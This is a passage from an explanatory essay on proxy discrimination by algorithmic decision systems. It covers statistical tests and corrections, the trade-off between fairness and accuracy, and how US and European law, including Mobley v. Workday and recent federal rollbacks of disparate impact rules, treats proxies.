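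Swisher compares the ceiling to the four-fifths rule, a US guideline that treats a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of disparate impact. He admits that any number would be somewhat arbitrary, but 0.1 bits would be far more lenient than that rule. A model that recommends 50% of White applicants and 40% of Black applicants just meets the four-fifths rule, yet with groups of equal size, the mutual information between race and recommendation is only about 0.007 bits.

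The ceiling is weakest for selective decisions. If a model recommends 5% of White applicants and no Black applicants, the mutual information is only 0.025 bits, because nearly everyone is rejected and a rejection reveals little about race. Swisher suggests that the ceiling could be 10% of the information in the protected attribute, but with two equal groups that is still 0.1 bits. Dividing the mutual information by the information in the output would work better here, since this model would score 15%.

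Swisher's further claim, that the test captures proxy discrimination directly, is harder to defend, because the test measures how closely decisions track race, whatever the reason. If an employer needs tall workers and measures their height, its decisions will reveal a good deal about applicants' sex, even though it isn't using height as a proxy for sex. The test would also miss the redlining that the bank hid, giving the bank a score of zero. Prince and Schwarcz make the general point that outcome data can reveal a disparate impact but not whether a proxy caused it.

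They do think such data can raise suspicion if the comparison is well chosen. Suppose two similar large employers use AI in hiring, and only one of them pays for its employees' health insurance. If that employer hires far fewer people who have had genetic tests, its model is probably using proxies for genetic risk, because only that employer would save money by doing so.

### Putting the attribute back

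A more direct test, which follows from Prince and Schwarcz's definition, is to add the protected attribute to the model. The credit-score study mentioned earlier, *Do Credit-Based Insurance Scores Proxy for Income in Predicting Auto Claim Risk?* (Morris, Schwarcz and Teitelbaum, 2016), used the same logic. Earlier researchers had only the average income of a customer's neighbourhood. Morris and colleagues studied households that bought both car and home insurance from one US company, so they could also use the insured value of each home as an indicator of the household's income.

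Their finding of no proxy effect is good evidence about this insurer's homeowners. It is weaker evidence about people who don't own a home, who tend to be poorer, and it doesn't cover race.

When the test does find a proxy effect, the same regression can also remove it. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, propose including the protected attribute when training the model, so that the other features no longer absorb its effect. When the firm scores people, it then replaces each person's attribute with the population average.

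The two-zone example shows how this works. The groups live where they did before, but this time the default rate is 8%, plus 10 points for members of A and 4 points for residents of zone 1:

default rate = 8 + 10 × group + 4 × zone

A blind model scores zone 1 at 8 + 4 + 0.9 × 10 = 21% and zone 2 at 8 + 0.1 × 10 = 9%. Under Pope and Sydnor's method, the lender estimates the full equation and then sets group to 0.5 for everyone, because half the population belongs to group A. Zone 1 then gets 8 + 5 + 4 = 17%, and zone 2 gets 8 + 5 = 13%.

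| Model | Score in zone 1 | Score in zone 2 | Group gap | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group included | A 22%, B 12% | A 18%, B 8% | 13.2 points | 0 |
| Blind | 21% | 9% | 9.6 points | 3.0 points |
| Pope and Sydnor | 17% | 13% | 3.2 points | 5.0 points |
| Group and zone both deleted | 15% | 15% | 0 | 6.7 points |

(The typical error is the root-mean-square difference between people's scores and their true risk.)

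The adjustment removes two-thirds of the blind model's group gap. The remaining 3.2 points are the zone's own effect of 4 points multiplied by the 0.8 difference between the shares of A and B living in zone 1. This remaining gap is a disparate impact but not a proxy effect. The method is less accurate than the blind model, since every member of A now gets a score 5 points below their true risk and every member of B 5 points above it. Pope and Sydnor claim that it keeps more accuracy than banning the contentious variable outright, and the last row supports this.

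The arithmetic is this simple because the equation adds the effect of group to the effect of zone. If living in zone 1 instead added 8 points for members of A and nothing for members of B, setting group to 0.5 would give everyone in zone 1 an extra 4 points. This would raise the scores of B's members for a risk they don't have. If A were a fifth of the population, the same procedure would set group to 0.2 and add 1.6 points, and neither figure is obviously the zone's own effect.

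Flexible models add practical difficulties. A decision tree might split group at 0.5, in which case it would treat a person entered as 0.5 as a full member of one group. The lender can avoid this by scoring each person twice, once as a member of each group, and averaging the results. It is harder to make sure that, during training, the model attributes the effect of group to group rather than to zone. A random forest, for example, usually considers only some of the features at each split. When group is not among them, the forest can use zone instead, and changing the group entry later will not undo that.

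### Changing the representation or the causal path

Another approach removes the attribute's traces before the model makes its decision. Some methods convert people's records into new features that are no longer associated with the attribute, so the outputs of any model trained on them will have little association with it either. Datta and colleagues object that one influential method of this type equalises outcomes without eliminating proxy use.

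With language models, developers can intervene later, by changing the internal numbers that represent a text. Karvonen and Marks significantly reduced racial bias this way in their 2025 résumé experiments. But their method removes information along one direction, so it could miss a trait that the model also represents in another way.

Methods based on causal graphs aim to be more selective. A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows show what affects what, for example from race to neighbourhood and from neighbourhood to a loan decision. In 2017, Niki Kilbertus and colleagues used such graphs to define proxy discrimination. An analyst can mark some variables as acceptable routes for the protected attribute's influence and then try to block the other routes. Yeom and colleagues made a similar exception for gang membership.

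A causal graph could distinguish a height requirement from a proxy for sex, which mutual information cannot do. But the answer depends on the graph being correct, and observational data often fit several graphs equally well. Yeom and colleagues avoid this problem by treating any association with the attribute as suspect, whether or not the attribute caused it. As a result, their method flags more harmless features.

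### The cost in data and accuracy

Nearly all these methods require knowing the protected attributes of the people in a data set, which the law sometimes restricts. Swisher says that his test needs only the training data, but a lender that has never recorded race can't apply the test to race. Pope and Sydnor's method needs the attribute only for training, so new applicants don't have to state it. Datta and colleagues accept that an auditor may have to infer the attribute from other data. They admit that this may seem ethically ambiguous, but argue that inferring a trait to prevent its misuse serves a different purpose from inferring it to make a decision. Errors in the inferred attributes would still carry over into the audit.

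Johnson is more concerned with accuracy. She imagines a program that learns to recognise "presidential" people from their skin tone and how femininely they dress, using past candidates for the US presidency as examples. It will reject women even though its data doesn't include anyone's sex. A programmer could break the pattern by adding counterexamples to the data, but few exist, and the program would then be worse at predicting whom Americans have elected.

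Johnson's more realistic case is a philosophy department that makes job applications anonymous and judges candidates by their publications. Women hold about 25% of philosophy posts but write only 14–16% of the published papers, according to a 2018 study she cites. Relying on publications therefore puts women at a disadvantage. Ignoring publications deprives the committee of a reasonable sign of who will do good work, and Johnson doubts that any other criterion would avoid similar objections. She argues that decisions are likely to become less accurate as decision-makers give up more proxies. She concludes that algorithmic bias has no purely algorithmic solution.

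One reply, which Johnson makes herself, is that the measure of accuracy may reflect past injustice. If "a good hire" means someone who meets the usual standards for tenure, and those standards reward advantages that men have had, then a more accurate prediction is partly a better prediction of who had those advantages. This weakens the idea that a department must choose between fairness and excellence, but it doesn't give the department a neutral measure. Johnson notes that other measures, such as contributions to diversity, also involve moral and political judgements.

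Another reply is that the conflict between accuracy and fairness comes partly from withholding protected attributes from the model. Swisher cites a 2020 article in which Hellman argues that using these attributes within an algorithm can improve both. Suppose journals are less willing to accept women's papers, so that a woman with four publications does as good work as a man with five. A model that isn't given the candidates' sex ranks the man higher, while one that is given it can learn to rank them equally, which is more accurate and fairer to the woman. Johnson agrees that using the attribute openly may be better than trying to ignore it, though she leaves the details for later work.

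That model makes the right adjustment only if its target is the quality of the work, judged independently of the journals. If the target is the number of papers a candidate goes on to publish, the same journals will reduce the woman's later total too. Given her sex, the model would then predict fewer papers for her than for a man with the same record. Using the attribute can therefore remove the conflict in some cases and worsen it in others, so the department has to choose the target before any algorithm can help.

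## How discrimination law treats proxies

Lawmakers usually try to stop proxy discrimination either by listing features that firms may not use or by making firms justify practices that disproportionately harm a protected group. Prince and Schwarcz argue that both methods can work against a person who discriminates on purpose but are unlikely to work against a model.

### Lists of forbidden proxies

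The clearest example of a law that lists banned proxies is the federal Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 (GINA). Congress realised that banning employers and health insurers from using genetic test results would achieve little if they could use family history instead. GINA therefore defines "genetic information" to include family medical history, participation in genetic research and visits to a genetic counsellor. Some states similarly forbid insurers to use credit scores or zip codes, and in 2019 New York and California extended their legal definitions of race to include hairstyles associated with race.

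These lists contain the proxies a person would think of. Prince and Schwarcz point out that a model with no record of visits to a counsellor could just as easily use something less obvious, such as membership of an online genetics community.

GINA may have done more to restrain people. A review of its first ten years in court found no claim that an employer had acted on a genetic test result. Workers instead complained that employers had used family history or collected information they weren't allowed to have.

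### The three steps of a disparate impact claim

In a disparate impact claim under Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination, a rejected applicant first has to show that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group. The employer then has to show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. Housing and credit claims have followed a similar pattern.

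Prince and Schwarcz expect firms to win at the business-necessity stage. A bank whose model relies on a proxy can truthfully say that the proxy predicts who will repay, whereas a bank that redlines on purpose has to invent a reason, which a plaintiff can expose as a pretext.

This depends on courts accepting prediction as a sufficient justification. James Grimmelmann, a law professor, and Daniel Westreich, an epidemiologist, have argued that an employer should also have to explain why its model's scores correlate with good performance. If a court agreed, the defence would be much harder to establish, particularly for a model that nobody fully understands.

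Swisher sees an earlier obstacle, because the plaintiff has to identify which practice caused the harm, and a model's features may cause it only in combination. In employment cases this is less serious than it sounds, because since 1991 Title VII has let plaintiffs challenge a whole decision-making process when its elements can't be separated.

GINA excludes disparate-impact claims for genetic information, and state insurance law generally excludes them too. Prince and Schwarcz worry most about traits like genetic risk, which predict costs and have no neutral substitute. Often, the law protects these traits only by including them in a list of factors that can't be used.

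### Looking for a fairer model

Prince and Schwarcz also doubt that plaintiffs can find a less discriminatory alternative, since a trained model is already very good at predicting its target. Emily Black and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023) that developers can usually build many models that are about equally accurate but make their mistakes on different people. Suppose two lending models each wrongly reject 100 creditworthy applicants. One rejects 70 from group A and 30 from group B, while the other rejects 50 from each. If the models are otherwise the same, the bank loses nothing by choosing the second.

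Fagan's *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* proposes a rule that a firm should remove proxies whenever doing so does not reduce accuracy. In its main example, a bank finds that divorced people default more often. The law forbids the bank to use marital status, so its model uses changes of surname and the number of joint accounts, which predict default only because they indicate divorce. A statistician then replaces both with military service, which is unrelated to marital status, and the model predicts just as well.

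The example can't work as described, because if marital status completely explains the risk of default, a feature unrelated to marital status would predict nothing. The same is true of the first two-zone example, where only group membership affects default. The only way to close the gap there is to ignore the zone and give everyone a score of 15%, which is less accurate.

A search for a fairer model is therefore most likely to succeed when the firm has overlooked a more direct measure, such as how carefully a customer drives, or when several models are nearly tied. It won't help with the Huntington's gene, which has no equally accurate substitute. Success also depends on how much accuracy a court would ask a firm to give up. Fagan mostly takes no position on that, but thinks plaintiffs are best placed to search, provided they can get the data.

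### Other rules and their costs

The most drastic remedy Prince and Schwarcz consider is to forbid every feature a regulator hasn't approved. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 does this for much of American health insurance by letting insurers set premiums using only the number of people covered, where they live, their age and whether they smoke. Age and smoking are signs of a person's health, but Congress chose them deliberately. A model can't infer a customer's illnesses from gym membership or medical debt if it never receives either.

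Such tight limits remove most of what makes the model useful. When insurers can't charge sick customers more, healthy ones pay more than their own risk justifies and may drop out, which raises premiums for everyone who stays. Congress tried to prevent this by requiring most people to buy insurance. Some insurers have also looked for other ways to attract healthy customers, including one that used a square-dancing event to draw fit pensioners. Prince and Schwarcz doubt that lawmakers would accept the same limits for loans, where nobody is required to take part.

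Giving models more data sometimes reduces discrimination. "Ban the box" laws stop employers from asking about criminal records on application forms, and they may have widened racial gaps in hiring, because some employers now use an applicant's race to guess whether they have a record. An employer that could see the record would have no reason to guess. But applicants would lose privacy, and a model might use the extra data to infer race more accurately.

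A transparency rule would make firms report how their models treat each protected group. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act already requires most mortgage lenders to publish applicants' race, sex and income and the home's location, and researchers have used this data to uncover redlining. Similar data about genetic risk would be harder to publish without exposing individuals. Disclosure also shows only that a disparity exists, so Prince and Schwarcz would combine it with a stronger rule.

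One such rule would require a plausible causal explanation for the features that matter most. In 2019 New York's financial regulator told life insurers that they might be discriminating unfairly if they used outside data with no demonstrable causal link to mortality. Prince and Schwarcz imagine an insurer that analyses applicants' photographs. Under the rule, it could consider stained teeth, which suggest smoking, but not hairstyle. Prince and Schwarcz accept that nobody could write an explanation for each of the 70,000 variables in some models, and that it isn't always possible to tell which variables a model uses.

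They also claim that a feature with a causal link to the outcome cannot be a proxy, which is too strong. In the second two-zone example, living in zone 1 added 4 points to the risk of default, but the blind model added 8 because the zone also indicated group membership. A regulator who asked only for a causal story would approve the feature and leave the extra 4 points in place. Pope and Sydnor's correction would remove them, but it raises legal problems because it requires the firm to use the protected attribute in training.

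### *Mobley v. Workday*

The best-known American test of these rules concerns Workday, a company whose software helps employers manage hiring. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over forty and disabled, applied for more than a hundred jobs through employers that used it. According to Swisher, they all rejected him, sometimes in emails sent at two in the morning. He sued in California in 2023. In July 2024 the court dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let his disparate impact claims go ahead. Swisher attributes the dismissal to the fact that an algorithm has no intent.

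On May 16, 2025, Judge Rita Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants can choose to join. *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action*, a summary by the law firm Fisher Phillips, notes that this certification was preliminary. More than 15,000 people have since joined.

The plaintiffs then tried to get the data they would need to prove a disparity. On May 29, 2026, a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over the results of its bias tests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that attorney-client privilege covered the results because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. The judge also declined to make Workday produce its customers' records of applicants because Workday had no right to demand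 them, although some customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. She did order Workday to produce government filings about its own workforce, because it uses the same tools itself.

In June, Judge Lin let one plaintiff add an allegation about proxies to her disability claim, according to a second summary by the same lawyers, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. The plaintiff alleged that hiring tools can infer illness from medical leave or from patterns that suggest treatment and recovery. The decision allowed her to argue this, but whether the tools do it remains unproved.

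Workday asked the court on November 10, 2026 to break up the age collective and to reject wider classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's argument that no evidence shows that its AI features ever scored most of the people who joined. Workday also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data they obtained doesn't contain it. If that is right, the plaintiffs face the problem the transparency rule is meant to solve. Judge Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

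### The federal retreat from disparate impact

While Mobley's case continued, the federal government moved against disparate impact, the doctrine the case relies on. Orrick's *HUD moves to eliminate disparate impact rules under Fair Housing Act* (2026) summarises Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025, as directing agencies to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible. Private plaintiffs can still bring disparate impact claims under Title VII and the Fair Housing Act, because an executive order can't repeal a statute. Title VII itself provides for these claims, and the Supreme Court recognised them under the Fair Housing Act in 2015.

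In January, the housing department (HUD, 2026) proposed to delete its disparate impact rules under the Fair Housing Act and let judges interpret the law. The proposal was not yet final in August, when HUD reopened it for public comment and proposed to remove similar rules for organisations that receive its funding.

Other departments have already removed such rules, which they had adopted under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. Title VI forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. The Justice Department went first, in December 2025, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*. The health department followed on July 24, 2026 with a rule that took effect immediately, as LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* reports. ABC News'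 *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) describes a similar change for schools that month. The Supreme Court held in 2001 that private individuals can't sue to enforce Title VI's disparate impact rules, so if an agency stops enforcing them, nobody else can take over.

In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to declare that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover disparate impact, to narrow the ban on discouraging applicants, and to restrict credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from lawyers challenging the change, says the bureau then eliminated or narrowed three protections. The lawyers filed suit on October 29, 2026. It is the second such case, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

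Some states are moving the other way. *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026) reports that fourteen state attorneys general declared in September 2026 that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in housing, lending and employment. Colorado had already gone further in insurance, where disparate impact claims are usually unavailable. Its 2021 law covers outside consumer data, and models that use such data, if they correlate with a protected attribute and disproportionately harm the protected group. The harm is unlawful only if it exceeds what the data's "reasonable correlation" with insurance losses and costs would justify, so an insurer can still defend a proxy that predicts claims well.

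Colorado's broader AI Act, passed in 2024, required developers and users of AI in areas such as hiring and lending to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, including unlawful differences in impact. In 2025, legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, and President Trump criticised it in another executive order.

### Proxies chosen to help

The Trump administration still uses the idea of a proxy. On July 29, 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi issued a memorandum warning organisations that receive federal money against "unlawful proxies", meaning neutral criteria that they choose as substitutes for race or sex. Her examples include asking job applicants about their "lived experience" or "cultural competence", and recruiting in particular places because of their racial make-up.

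This is the intent account from *Feeney*. On its face it applies whichever group benefits, but combined with the retreat from disparate impact, it has uneven results for models. Federal agencies that follow the executive order would not act against a bank whose algorithm unintentionally turns away Black borrowers by postcode, but a federally funded lender that used postcode to reach more Black borrowers would risk losing its funding.

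The memorandum is guidance, and the courts have not fully adopted its view. In 2023 a federal appeals court upheld a Virginia high school's new admissions policy, which reserved places for pupils from every local middle school. Parents had argued that the school board designed the policy to reduce the number of Asian American pupils. In 2024 the Supreme Court declined to hear their appeal.

The Supreme Court's ruling on university admissions, *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), partly supports both sides. It held that universities may not give applicants an advantage for their race, partly because places are limited, so an advantage for one applicant disadvantages another. The Court added that "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly". But it let universities consider how race has affected an individual's life. Fagan reads the decision as leaving universities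 free to recruit by family income, languages spoken or parents' education, even though all correlate with race.

Under *Students for Fair Admissions*, the hardest corrections to defend are those that give two otherwise identical people different scores because of their race. Hellman's proposal to use protected attributes within an algorithm could do that. Pope and Sydnor's method is easier to defend, because two people who differ only in race get the same score. Even so, Prince and Schwarcz predicted in 2020 that a law requiring the method would face a constitutional challenge on the ground that the government was forcing firms to discriminate by race. The ruling has made that challenge more likely to succeed.

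Comparing several finished models and choosing the one with the smallest racial gap is probably safer still. *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) suggests, by analogy, that an employer would do better to compare the models before it scores any applicants. The Supreme Court held that a city had discriminated when it threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because too few Black candidates had passed. But the Court also said that, before giving a test, employers may consider how to design it so that everyone has a fair chance.

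### Direct discrimination in Europe

European law treats some proxies more strictly, because direct discrimination there doesn't require intent and a firm generally can't justify it. In 2011 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled against the use of sex to set insurance premiums, even though sex helps predict claims. A firm can justify indirect discrimination, however, by showing that it pursued a legitimate aim by proportionate means.

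The courts treat a feature that is "inextricably linked" to a protected attribute as the attribute itself. The standard example is pregnancy. In 1990 the Court held that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) adapts this idea to algorithms. Under its test, a claimant would have to show *proxy capacity*, meaning that a feature or combination of features is inextricably linked to the attribute, and *proxy use*, meaning that the model relied on it in a way that left the claimant worse off.

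Courts have never said exactly how closely a proxy must track a protected characteristic for its use to count as direct discrimination. British judges require that everyone the criterion disadvantages belong to the protected group. In a 1990 case, a swimming pool gave free entry to people of state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. The only people who had to pay because of the different ages were men between 60 and 64, so this was direct discrimination. The Court of Justice is a little more flexible. It has said a workplace ban on large, conspicuous religious or political symbols may be direct religious discrimination, although some people wear such symbols for political reasons.

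Weerts and colleagues conclude that the link between the feature and the protected attribute has to be deterministic, and that a strong correlation isn't enough. The claimant should be able to say that the feature would have been different *but for* the protected attribute. To count as proxy use, the feature must also have had a significant influence on the decision, though it need not be the main reason for it.

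They illustrate this with the Adult data set, in which Datta and colleagues found that relationship status revealed gender. The mutual information between relationship and sex is only 0.271 on a scale from 0 to 1, because categories such as "unmarried" include many people of both sexes. But all but one of the 19,716 husbands are men, and all but three of the 2,331 wives are women. Averaging over all the categories hides this, and Swisher's test has the same weakness. The 23 people from Laos all have the same recorded race, but Weerts and colleagues doubt that a court would find an inextricable link between the two. The sample is tiny, and the Court of Justice has held that a person's country of birth doesn't establish their ethnic origin.

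A combination of features can also qualify. If a boys' school began admitting girls in a particular year, neither a person's age nor their attendance there reveals their sex, but the two together can identify people who must be men. It is unclear how complicated a combination the courts would accept.

Most proxies that models find would fail this test. Postcode doesn't determine race, and the wording of a résumé doesn't determine sex, so using either would normally be indirect discrimination, which the firm can try to justify, much as it can in America. Intent can still make the discrimination direct. In 2015 the Court of Justice considered the case of a Bulgarian electricity company that had placed its meters six metres up, out of customers' reach, in a mostly Roma district. The court held that this would be direct discrimination if the company had acted for reasons connected with ethnic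 origin.

European data protection law also makes it harder for firms to check their models for bias, because it restricts the use of sensitive information such as ethnicity, health and sexual orientation. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes an exception for developers of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and lending. They may process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but they must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They may not pass the sensitive data on, and they must delete it once they have corrected the bias.

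Under the 2024 text, this exception was due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending it to other AI systems and to the firms that use them. It also proposed postponing the main requirements for high-risk systems, in areas such as hiring and lending, until December 2027 at the latest. A firm doesn't need the exception to test its model for discrimination against women or older people, because sex and age are not on the list of sensitive data.
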